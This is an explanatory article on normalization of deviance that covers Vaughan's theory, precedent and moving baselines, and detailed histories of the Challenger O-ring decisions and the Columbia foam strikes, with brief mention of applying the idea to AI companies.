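# Normalization of deviance: how repeated small rule departures become accepted, in organizations and in AI

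## What normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable because earlier departures did no visible harm. The departure can be an act, such as skipping a check, or a condition, such as a part that wears faster than its designers allowed for. It can happen without anyone meaning to break a rule. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The book examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, although engineers at a contractor had warned the night before that cold might stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Writers on aviation, medicine, computer security and AI have since used the idea.

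Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes engineers and managers who together reached a view of their situation that let them "carry on as if nothing were wrong" while evidence of trouble kept arriving. A shorter definition attributed to her, reprinted in Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, says that people grow so used to deviant behavior that they no longer see it as deviant, even though they far exceed their own safety rules. That last clause causes much confusion. On Vaughan's reading, the hardware deviated by behaving in ways its designers had not predicted, and NASA's staff revised, flight by flight, how much of that behavior they would accept, without exceeding their own rules. Outsiders looking back would call this "deviance".

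### The five-step cycle

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts how she reconstructed NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found one sequence of five steps that recurred, launch after launch:

1. A sign of possible danger appears, such as damage to a part after a flight.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
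5. The next launch goes ahead.

A safe return at the fifth step becomes evidence for the next review. The first acceptance set a numerical engineering standard, and after a successful mission, that standard became a precedent for flying with the same fault again. Because two of the five steps are formal safeguards, the cycle looks cautious to the people carrying it out.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the accumulating damage did not break the cycle. Some signals were mixed because a flight without damage followed one with damage, and the engineers concluded that their fix had worked. Others were weak because the damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. When damage became frequent, it became routine, and the engineers took the repetition as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. A sudden jump in damage, or damage on every flight from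 one shared cause, might have shaken their confidence, but the damage grew by small amounts and each episode seemed to have its own local explanation.

### Conformity and the "amoral calculator"

Vaughan started from the opposite hypothesis. She was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and NASA's managers at first looked to her like amoral calculators, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The label belongs to a standard account of corporate wrongdoing, in which managers knowingly break a rule when they calculate that the gain outweighs the likely penalty. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had listed several rule violations, which seemed to fit this account.

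In the thirteenth month of her project, Vaughan checked the three most controversial of these against NASA's own procedures and found that all three complied. The language had also misled outsiders. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters, and likened the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other shuttle components and traced them to a procedure that predated the first shuttle flight. It required engineers to decide before every launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable, and the phrase on the chart meant that someone had done so.

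People may follow every rule and sincerely believe they are acting safely, partly because they followed the rules, and still exercise poor judgment. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment" and disagrees with the commission only about intent.

Some cases support the calculator account. Executives in a price-fixing conspiracy among makers of heavy electrical equipment admitted that they had known their conduct was illegal. Ford documents compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a dollar value placed on the deaths that a redesign would prevent. But Vaughan cites a review by the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies. She also argues that the price-fixers, though they knew the law, were conforming to the norms of their industry. If so, the two accounts can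 overlap, because a person can know that an act is illegal and still find it normal.

The two explanations call for different remedies. The threat of punishment works on someone who weighs the downsides of breaking a rule, but it has little effect on someone who sees none. If a company dismisses that person, the successor inherits the same deadlines, colleagues and files.

### Production pressure and structural secrecy

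Vaughan argues that two conditions sustained the group's belief. The first is production pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, budgets or rivals to keep output moving. In her account, it shaped which options seemed reasonable in the first place, and managers did not consciously give in to it. NASA did halt flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but stopping the program to study an ambiguous fault that the vehicle seemed to tolerate did not look like a sensible use of time and money.

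Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labor and hierarchy keep warnings from decision-makers without anyone hiding them. At NASA, the lowest tier of the pre-launch review involved thick packages of charts and arguments that could last all day. By the top tier, the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data had dropped out. The senior reviewers could challenge only what the working engineers brought them. Vaughan notes that adding rules about sharing information can make the problem worse, because people who receive more paperwork leave more of it unread.

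### The moving baseline

How far a group can drift from a rule through small departures depends on the baseline it judges each one against. Suppose a reviewer may approve anything up to 10% above the baseline. If the baseline is always the original limit *L*, the reviewer can never approve anything above 1.1 × *L*, but if it is the last departure accepted, *n* approvals can raise the accepted level to as much as *L* × 1.1ⁿ.

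| Approvals | Ceiling, judged against the last departure | Ceiling, judged against the original limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 × *L* | 1.10 × *L* |
| 5 | 1.61 × *L* | 1.10 × *L* |
| 10 | 2.59 × *L* | 1.10 × *L* |
| 20 | 6.73 × *L* | 1.10 × *L* |

If each approval raises a limit by 10% of its current value, the eighth approval takes it past double the original, and the tenth takes it to about 2.6 times the original.

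Suppose the part fails at twice its original limit. The reviewer of the eighth request can point to seven successes, but all of them were at lower levels than the one she must judge. Even repeated successes at a single level are weaker evidence than they seem, because a part with a 26% chance of failing on each use will still survive ten uses in a row about one time in twenty. Real departures are less regular than those in the table, with smaller steps and occasional reversals, but the allowed level can keep rising this way wherever each approval raises the baseline and nobody resets it.

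### Precedent, waivers and changed rules

The last departure becomes the baseline when people treat it as precedent, a reason to decide a similar case the same way. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer analyzed this kind of reasoning in his 1987 article "Precedent". A past case governs a new one only if someone has first classed the two as similar, so the outcome depends on which category they choose. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, as Schauer points out again in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*. An instruction to treat like cases alike therefore gives almost no guidance until someone specifies which similarities count.

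A maintenance team might accept a 2-millimeter crack in a bracket and find one of 2.2 millimeters a month later. If the team recorded its first decision as covering "cracks of up to 2 millimeters in this bracket", it has to justify accepting the new crack separately. If it recorded the decision under "minor cracks", the new crack is practically accepted already. If the category is "cracks slightly longer than the last one we accepted", each accepted crack allows a longer one, as in the compounding column of the table. In that case, the team probably hasn't noticed that it chose a category.

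In law, precedent binds even a judge who disagrees with the earlier ruling, as Schauer stresses in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, explains that the judge treats the earlier decision as itself a reason, whatever the merits of the argument behind it. Most organizations never give precedent this force, and engineers and managers can usually decline to follow it. For them a weaker function matters more, which *Precedent as Permission* describes in the case of judges. A past decision permits a similar one, offering a shortcut to a reasonably good answer and protection against outside pressure. A safety reviewer with a file of earlier approvals can skip repeating the analysis, and she has an answer for anyone who later asks why she signed.

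To show that precedent influenced a series of similar decisions, one needs evidence that people relied on the earlier ones, for instance by citing them or comparing the new case with them. Similarity alone is not proof, because the same deadline could have led people to make the same choice each time without considering earlier decisions.

The kind of earlier decision also matters. An excuse overlooks one departure for reasons specific to that occasion and leaves the rule unchanged. A waiver is a formal decision to proceed even though a requirement is not met. Vaughan explains that at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, but that members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". A rule change replaces the standard openly and for everyone, so critics can examine it. Normalization occurs when a series of excuses or waivers has the effect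 of a rule change although nobody decided to make one. The old requirement stays in the manual, but in practice the limit is whatever the last approval allowed.

### Neighboring theories

Ansell, in *Disaster Incubation*, groups Vaughan's idea with several others that describe how disasters develop inside organizations. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner wrote of an incubation period, the years before a disaster in which warnings pile up unheeded because they clash with what people believe about hazards. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that everyday behavior moves toward the boundary of safe operation because workers look for the least effort and managers press for efficiency. He adds that where several defenses back each other up, the loss of one has no visible effect. Scott Snook, who studied the accidental shooting down of two US Army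 helicopters over Iraq in 1994, describes "practical drift", in which separate units each adapt the written procedure to their own work until their practices no longer fit together. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), who apply Vaughan's framework to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, summarize Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" as a process in which each small adaptation makes the next easier to rationalize.

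The theories overlap but call for different evidence. Rasmussen's migration can happen without any review, through thousands of small adjustments that no one would call decisions. Vaughan's cycle at NASA proceeded through formal acts of acceptance, so an investigator can check whether such acts occurred.

### Four questions for any case

Normalization of deviance requires a standard that existed before the departures began. The standard may be a written procedure or, as with the space shuttle's boosters, a design expectation about how a part should perform.

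It matters who accepted the departure. One person's bad habit is different from a practice that colleagues and supervisors knew about and allowed to continue. It also matters whether the people with the power to object ever received information about it.

Minutes, waivers and test reports often show whether reviewers compared a new departure with the original standard or with the last departure they had accepted.

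The hardest of the four questions is what evidence would distinguish drift from justified learning, because both can go through the same five steps. People who write a standard before anyone has operated the machine will get some of it wrong, and a group that never revised its limits would be stuck with those errors. A revision is well supported when people can explain why the departure is harmless, have said in advance what the next trial should show, and have tested the conditions most likely to prove them wrong, but poorly supported when the main argument is that nothing has happened so far. By Vaughan's account, the booster engineers knew that their design was working but didn't understand why, and concern about cost and schedule kept them from halting flights long enough to find out.

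## The O-rings on Challenger, 1977 to 1986

The seals that failed on Challenger were rubber rings in the joints of its solid-fuel booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, collected nine years of memos, test results and review charts about the rings.

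### How the joint was meant to seal

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with propellant. At a joint, the rim of one case (the tang) slotted into a U-shaped channel on the rim of the next (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap. Workers packed putty in front of the rings as a heat shield. At ignition, gas pressure would push the putty toward the rings, the putty would compress the air behind it, and the air would drive the first ring, called the primary, into the gap. If the primary did not seal, the secondary ring would seal the gap in the same way.

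Thiokol had based the joint on the one in the Air Force's reliable Titan III rocket, which had a single ring. The Titan's tightly fitting insulation held back most of the hot gas, but the shuttle had only putty to do this. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so even slight erosion, meaning rubber burned away by the gas, was a sign that the joint was not working as designed.

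Each booster had three field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site, and a nozzle joint of a somewhat different design. A field joint failed on Challenger, but much of the worst earlier damage was in nozzle joints, and the histories of the two joint types became mixed together.

### A backup that might not work, 1977 to 1983

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The metal surfaces of the joint bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint tighter. Because of this "joint rotation", the gap would widen in the first fraction of a second after ignition, when the rings had to fill it, and the secondary ring might lose contact with the metal.

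Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it. In October 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply to them. Ray also took the measurements to two seal manufacturers, and staff at one of them told him the gap was larger than any they had seen. NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tighten the fit), and in September 1980 its specialists judged the safety factors adequate. They had now accepted a joint that opened under pressure, as long as the rings could still fill the gap.

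Two months later NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R". The 1 meant that the joint's failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R meant that it had a backup part. But according to the joint's entry on the official list, nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Marshall did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next launch. Thiokol suspected small holes in the putty, which would have focused a jet of gas on one spot, and began testing how workers applied the putty. Because the suspected cause was local and probably fixable, the damage did not seem to be evidence against the design.

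More tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring was no longer a dependable backup once the joint had rotated, as Ray had argued for five years. In December they removed the R, for "redundant", from the joint's criticality rating. A program rule required systems of this kind to survive a failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two other officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. The written justification cited the Titan's success with one ring, along with pressure tests and motor firings.

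Most of the people involved still believed the joint had a backup. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle program, testified that he expected the second ring to work except when several unfavorable dimensions coincided. Staff at Marshall and Thiokol went on writing "1R", the rating for a joint with a backup, in their documents long afterward. NASA's official position was now stricter than its own people's view, and reviewers kept citing a backup even though the joint was no longer officially rated as having one.

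### Erosion gets a limit, 1984

Damage was infrequent until February 1984, when flight 41-B came back with erosion in both a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

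Until then, the design had allowed no erosion. The new allowance of 0.090 inches was only about 5% less than the depth the test had shown to be safe. Later tests raised the safe depth to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, compared that figure with the 0.053 inches seen in 1981 and told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman rejected this way of counting. He was discussing a similar claim, that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a "safety factor of three." If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the load its designers expected, the design has failed and has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Feynman also looked at how the engineers had predicted erosion. They had fitted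 a curve to measurements on a similar material, and some of those measurements were twice or half the value on the curve. An error of that size would have turned 0.090 inches into 0.180, well beyond anything the tests had covered.

Meanwhile, a safety check was making erosion more common. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the rings to see whether they sealed, but the putty could hold the pressure and hide a bad ring. Thiokol recommended a higher test pressure, and NASA agreed. The pressure for field joints rose in steps from 50 to 200 psi, which was enough to blow holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. Field joints had shown one anomaly in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half of missions had one. In nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure increased.

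The engineers knew about this trade-off and kept the stronger check because they thought a ring that had never sealed was worse than one with some erosion. That choice was defensible, but it also gave them a ready explanation for each new case of damage, and they worried less about damage they could explain.

In April 1984 NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the sealing procedures. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but the review was not finished until August 1985, after the shuttle had flown nine more missions.

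### The cold flight and the launch constraint, 1985

Flight 51-C lifted off on January 24, 1985, with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Four joints were damaged. In two field joints, gas had blown past the primary ring before it seated, which engineers call blow-by. For the first time, a secondary ring showed signs of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said the grease between the rings had turned black "just like coal".

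In February Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might also have it. Thiokol concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". Its engineers added that the earlier flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so a repeat seemed unlikely.

Marshall's project office received this analysis in 18 pages, but headquarters saw only one chart, which left out temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review for flight 41-C. It documents NASA's reliance on precedent, but the earlier approval had covered erosion without blow-by or cold, and NASA had officially stopped classifying the O-rings as redundant more than two years before the chart was presented.

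Thiokol tested how cold affected the O-rings. Its engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and then drew the plates apart about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. The whole sealing process in a real joint took about 0.6 seconds. These results were available by June 1985, but nobody used them to set a minimum launch temperature.

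Later that month, Thiokol's staff took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, more than twice the latest model's maximum of 0.070. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inches. Mulloy responded by imposing a "launch constraint", which Marshall defined as an open problem that blocked a launch until engineers resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not recur on that flight.

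This time, the explanation was that the nozzle's leak check, still at 100 psi, had let putty hide a faulty ring. Marshall raised the pressure to 200 psi, and Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He testified that a constraint meant his team had to ask whether new observations were "within our experience base". Officials above Marshall did not know the constraint existed, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to them.

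Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not imposed a constraint on the field joints as well. She pointed out that their safety rested on the same sort of analysis that had just proved wrong for the nozzle. Mulloy replied that the predicted maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and that field joints already had the stronger leak check. His distinction was valid, but passing the check did not guarantee a seal. In November, flight 61-B had blow-by in a nozzle joint that had passed the check at 200 psi.

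Vaughan describes the history of the O-rings as a "gradual slide". The range of things that counted as normal grew from erosion in one joint to erosion in several, then blow-by, then heat on a secondary ring. But the burns in field joints never got deeper than in 1981. Because the group was accepting a wider range of problems rather than a higher value on one measure, the change was harder to see on a chart.

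By the summer of 1985, some Thiokol engineers were alarmed. In a July 31 memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly wrote that he wanted management to be "fully aware of the seriousness" of the erosion. He warned that if a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Three weeks later, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters on every case of erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the 200 psi check and met two other conditions.

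Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seal, but the task force lacked staff and support. Robert Ebeling, one of its members, opened a progress report in October with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol proposed closing the problem in Marshall's tracking system, although the redesign was far from finished. When Rogers asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had requested this, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, a clerk marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error, but because of it the review for Challenger's last flight listed no open constraint.

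### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience.

Boisjoly explained the reasoning to the Commission. Cold rubber is harder, and he compared sealing with it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The primary ring would take longer to seat, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal either. People on the call asked him to quantify this, and he said he could not. When someone pointed out that an October flight had blow-by at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had much more, and that he had seen the parts himself.

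George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. By his own account, he may have added that NASA might be unable to launch until April under such a rule.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over their case again. Then Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said the company had to make a management decision, and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision. In a new statement, they called the temperature data inconclusive and argued that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion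 so far, and that the secondary ring was in position to seal if the primary failed. When the line reopened, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

At a normal review, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not realize this had changed until several days later.

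The switch in the burden of proof decided the outcome because there was so little evidence. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, and that lack of data favored launching once the people who wanted to wait had to prove their case. At the hearings, Feynman pointed out how hopeless Boisjoly's task had been. Five of the six field joints did not fail on launch day, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

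The earlier approvals raised the engineers' burden of proof. In 1981, blow-by alone would have been a reason for concern. By 1986, NASA had accepted it at both 53°F and 75°F, so the engineers had to show that the cold would produce something worse.

Mulloy did not tell the officials who ran the program about the argument. He believed that no launch criterion had been violated and that Marshall had resolved the matter at its own level. Challenger lifted off with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous launch. The Commission later established that the seals in the lowest field joint of the right booster had failed.

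### What 24 safe flights prove

Mulloy appealed to the 24 successful flights. If each flight independently has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Feynman found that estimates of *p* within NASA differed by a factor of a thousand.

| Chance of loss per flight | Basis | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |
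| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 25 (4%) | Record of solid rockets, for two boosters | 38% |
| About 1 in 8.5 (12%) | Upper bound at 95% confidence | 5% |

The 4% figure is based on a count by NASA's range safety officer, who found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and the shuttle's two boosters double that to 4%. The figure is rough and covers rockets in general, and he allowed that great care might bring the rate for a single rocket below 1 in 100. Even at a loss rate of 4%, the shuttle would have had a better than one-in-three chance of reaching its 25th flight without an accident.

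The last row is the loss rate at which 24 straight successes would have only a 5% chance of happening. From those 24 flights alone, no one could rule out a risk of nearly 12%. By the same test, it takes about 300 flights without a loss to show that the risk is below 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to show that it is below management's figure of 1 in 100,000, so that figure cannot have come from the flight record. Looking for its basis, Feynman found a NASA document stating that, because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

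The safe landings are only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', so they barely help to choose between the two. The condition of the rings was far more informative. Feynman argued that if the true risk was substantial, near failures should turn up within a reasonable number of flights, and they did. In a chart for the hearings, NASA counted erosion on 6 of 171 field joints and 16 of 57 nozzle joints. People came to find these numbers reassuring because, as the next lines of the chart record, every field joint examined had sealed anyway.

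The calculation also assumes that every flight carries the same risk. None of the 24 had been anywhere near as cold as the 25th.

### The flights without damage

The participants in the teleconference looked for a link between temperature and damage, but they considered only the flights with damage. Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, reanalyzed the data in 1989. They explain in their article's introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, that people had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature. Plotted against temperature, the seven remaining flights formed a rough U, with the most damage at the cold and warm ends, and showed no trend. Cherry wonders whether the participants would have read the plot correctly if the warmest of the seven flights had had one damaged ring instead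 of two.

Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. Sorted by temperature, they look quite different:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged field-joint rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

The middle column shows that every cold launch had damage, compared with only 3 of 19 warmer ones. The last column alone shows four cold flights and three warm ones, which looks like an even split. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about 0.4% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the line between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the data.

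Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, which needs no dividing line. The model assumes that the log-odds of damage to any one of the six primary rings change in a straight line with temperature. Fitted to Simonoff's data, it gives

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*,

where *p* is the chance that a given ring suffers damage and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Each degree of cold raises the odds by about 12%. The chance of damage to a ring is about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, so at Challenger's launch temperature the model predicts damage to about five of the six.

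A damaged O-ring can still seal, so the statisticians needed a further risk assessment to work out how likely damage was to lead to catastrophic failure. They estimated at least a 13% chance that one or more of the six field joints would fail this way at 31°F, and about a 2% chance if NASA had waited until it was 60°F. The 13% figure works out to about 2.3% per joint.

These estimates are uncertain because the curve extends 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and the statisticians already knew which variable to examine. However, they used only data from flights before the launch. The estimates also imply that Challenger was more likely than not to survive its launch. If it had, 31°F would have become part of the experience base, and the next engineer to object to a cold launch would have had a harder time making the case.

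### Pressure, conformity and fine-tuning

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "at the urging of Marshall" and against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall center, the Commission also found that managers had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous and had failed to tell their superiors. Vaughan argues instead that the managers followed their rules and believed what they said.

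The engineers who were there gave evidence for the Commission's view. Boisjoly testified that management was "under a lot of pressure to launch" and that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching. In July 1985 he had warned in a memo that NASA might give Thiokol's contract to a competitor. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers while his colleagues in Utah conferred. He told the managers he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions the motor was qualified for.

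McDonald's complaint bears on Vaughan's claim that people kept to the rules. He understood the motor to be qualified for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading "asinine", because the huge mass of propellant would hardly cool in a few hours of extreme cold, whatever happened to the seals. If Mulloy read the rule correctly, NASA complied with it, but the rule did not protect the seals, which were the part most sensitive to cold.

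Other testimony supports Vaughan. Columbia Magazine's account of her work reports that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and Boisjoly's testimony supports this. He had also accepted the earlier flights. He said his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions was the secondary ring's ability to seal in the first 0.17 seconds. McDonald had signed the December letter that proposed closing the problem. Mason said the remarks from Marshall made little difference to his thinking, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

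The unreported launch constraint is harder to reconcile with her account, because NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to higher management. Deliberate concealment does not explain it well either, because in August 1985 Marshall had helped brief headquarters on the whole history of O-ring erosion.

Pressure from a customer largely explains why four managers changed their minds within half an hour. It explains much less about the preceding years, when engineers and managers approved one flight after another on technical grounds that most of them seem to have believed. Ray, however, objected from the start, and Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but he told the Commission that the people he had said this to were "not the right people". Flights could continue as long as those with the authority to approve them accepted the departures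 as normal.

In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) offer a third explanation, which they call fine-tuning. Engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals while both try to learn from experience. As repeated success makes them more confident, they adjust the system, and each adjustment slightly lowers the odds of success, until something breaks. Past success plays a similar part in Vaughan's account, but Starbuck and Milliken put more weight on the different responsibilities of engineers and managers.

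The shuttle's main engines are arguably a better example of fine-tuning than its O-rings. Feynman describes an early rule under which NASA certified an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had run twice that long without failing. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Officials set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold margin. They also argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

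Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards for the software in the shuttle's flight computers. A separate group tested every new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, however, because they had gone so well for so long. The programmers worked for the same agency and had the same run of successful flights behind them. Starbuck and Milliken's claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs is therefore too strong, at least where people outside the project are responsible for finding faults and still judge them by the original standard.

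## Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle to a kind of damage it had accepted for years. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after liftoff and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the fullest account of why NASA was still flying with this problem.

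### A rule against debris

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, thick ice would have formed on the tank, broken off at launch and perhaps damaged the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. So workers covered the tank with an inch or two of foam and shaped thicker foam ramps by hand over some fittings. Two of these ramps covered the bipod, the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter.

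Tiles protected the orbiter's underside from the heat of re-entry, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon protected the front edges of its wings. Even a lightly pressed thumbnail could mark parts of this heat shield. The design requirements therefore allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from normal surface wear, and required the heat shield to survive only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds. During Columbia's last flight, engineers estimated that the foam had a volume of 1,200 cubic inches, a density of 2.4 pounds per cubic foot and a speed of about 700 feet per second. Those estimates give an energy of roughly 12,700 foot-pounds, two million times the design figure, although the foam hit at a shallow angle, which directed most of this energy along the wing.

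No shuttle flight ever met the debris requirements. Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after the first mission in 1981, and engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had foreseen the damage. The Board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available pictures. Another 34 missions had no pictures, but dents in the tiles suggest that foam came off on those too. On average, an orbiter returned with 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across.

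### From anomaly to maintenance

NASA had a procedure for stopping flights over a problem like this. If managers declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", a specific office had to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The left bipod ramp shed some of the largest pieces, and NASA handled its seven known losses as follows:

| Mission | Foam lost from the left bipod ramp | NASA's response |
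|---|---|---|
| STS-7, 1983 | 19 × 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, 1990 | Part of a 28-inch patch | Anomaly, closed with small vent holes in the foam |
| STS-50, 1992 | 26 × 10 inches | Anomalies, closed as "accepted flight risk" by one office and as not a safety issue by another |
| STS-52, 1992 | 8 × 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62, 1994 | 1 × 3 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
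| STS-112, 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 inches | No anomaly, only an "action" due after the next launch |
| STS-107, 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Anomaly, declared after the loss |

After the first of these losses, managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork for the next launch did not mention fixing the foam. NASA had always expected to replace tiles between flights and had budgeted for it, so repairing foam damage fitted easily into existing maintenance work. By 1990 reviewers were calling the damage a "turnaround issue", meaning it affected how quickly the orbiter could fly again. In 1992 a shuttle launched with a foam anomaly still open for the first time.

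Reviewers also used three formal labels, each defined for problems that NASA knew about and understood. An "in-family" problem was one NASA had seen before and analyzed. An "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA could not eliminate and considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that the problem posed no threat. Foam loss did not meet any of these definitions. It happened on most flights, but according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA did not fully understand why. NASA had introduced the "in-family" label after Challenger to draw more attention to unfamiliar problems, so familiar ones got less.

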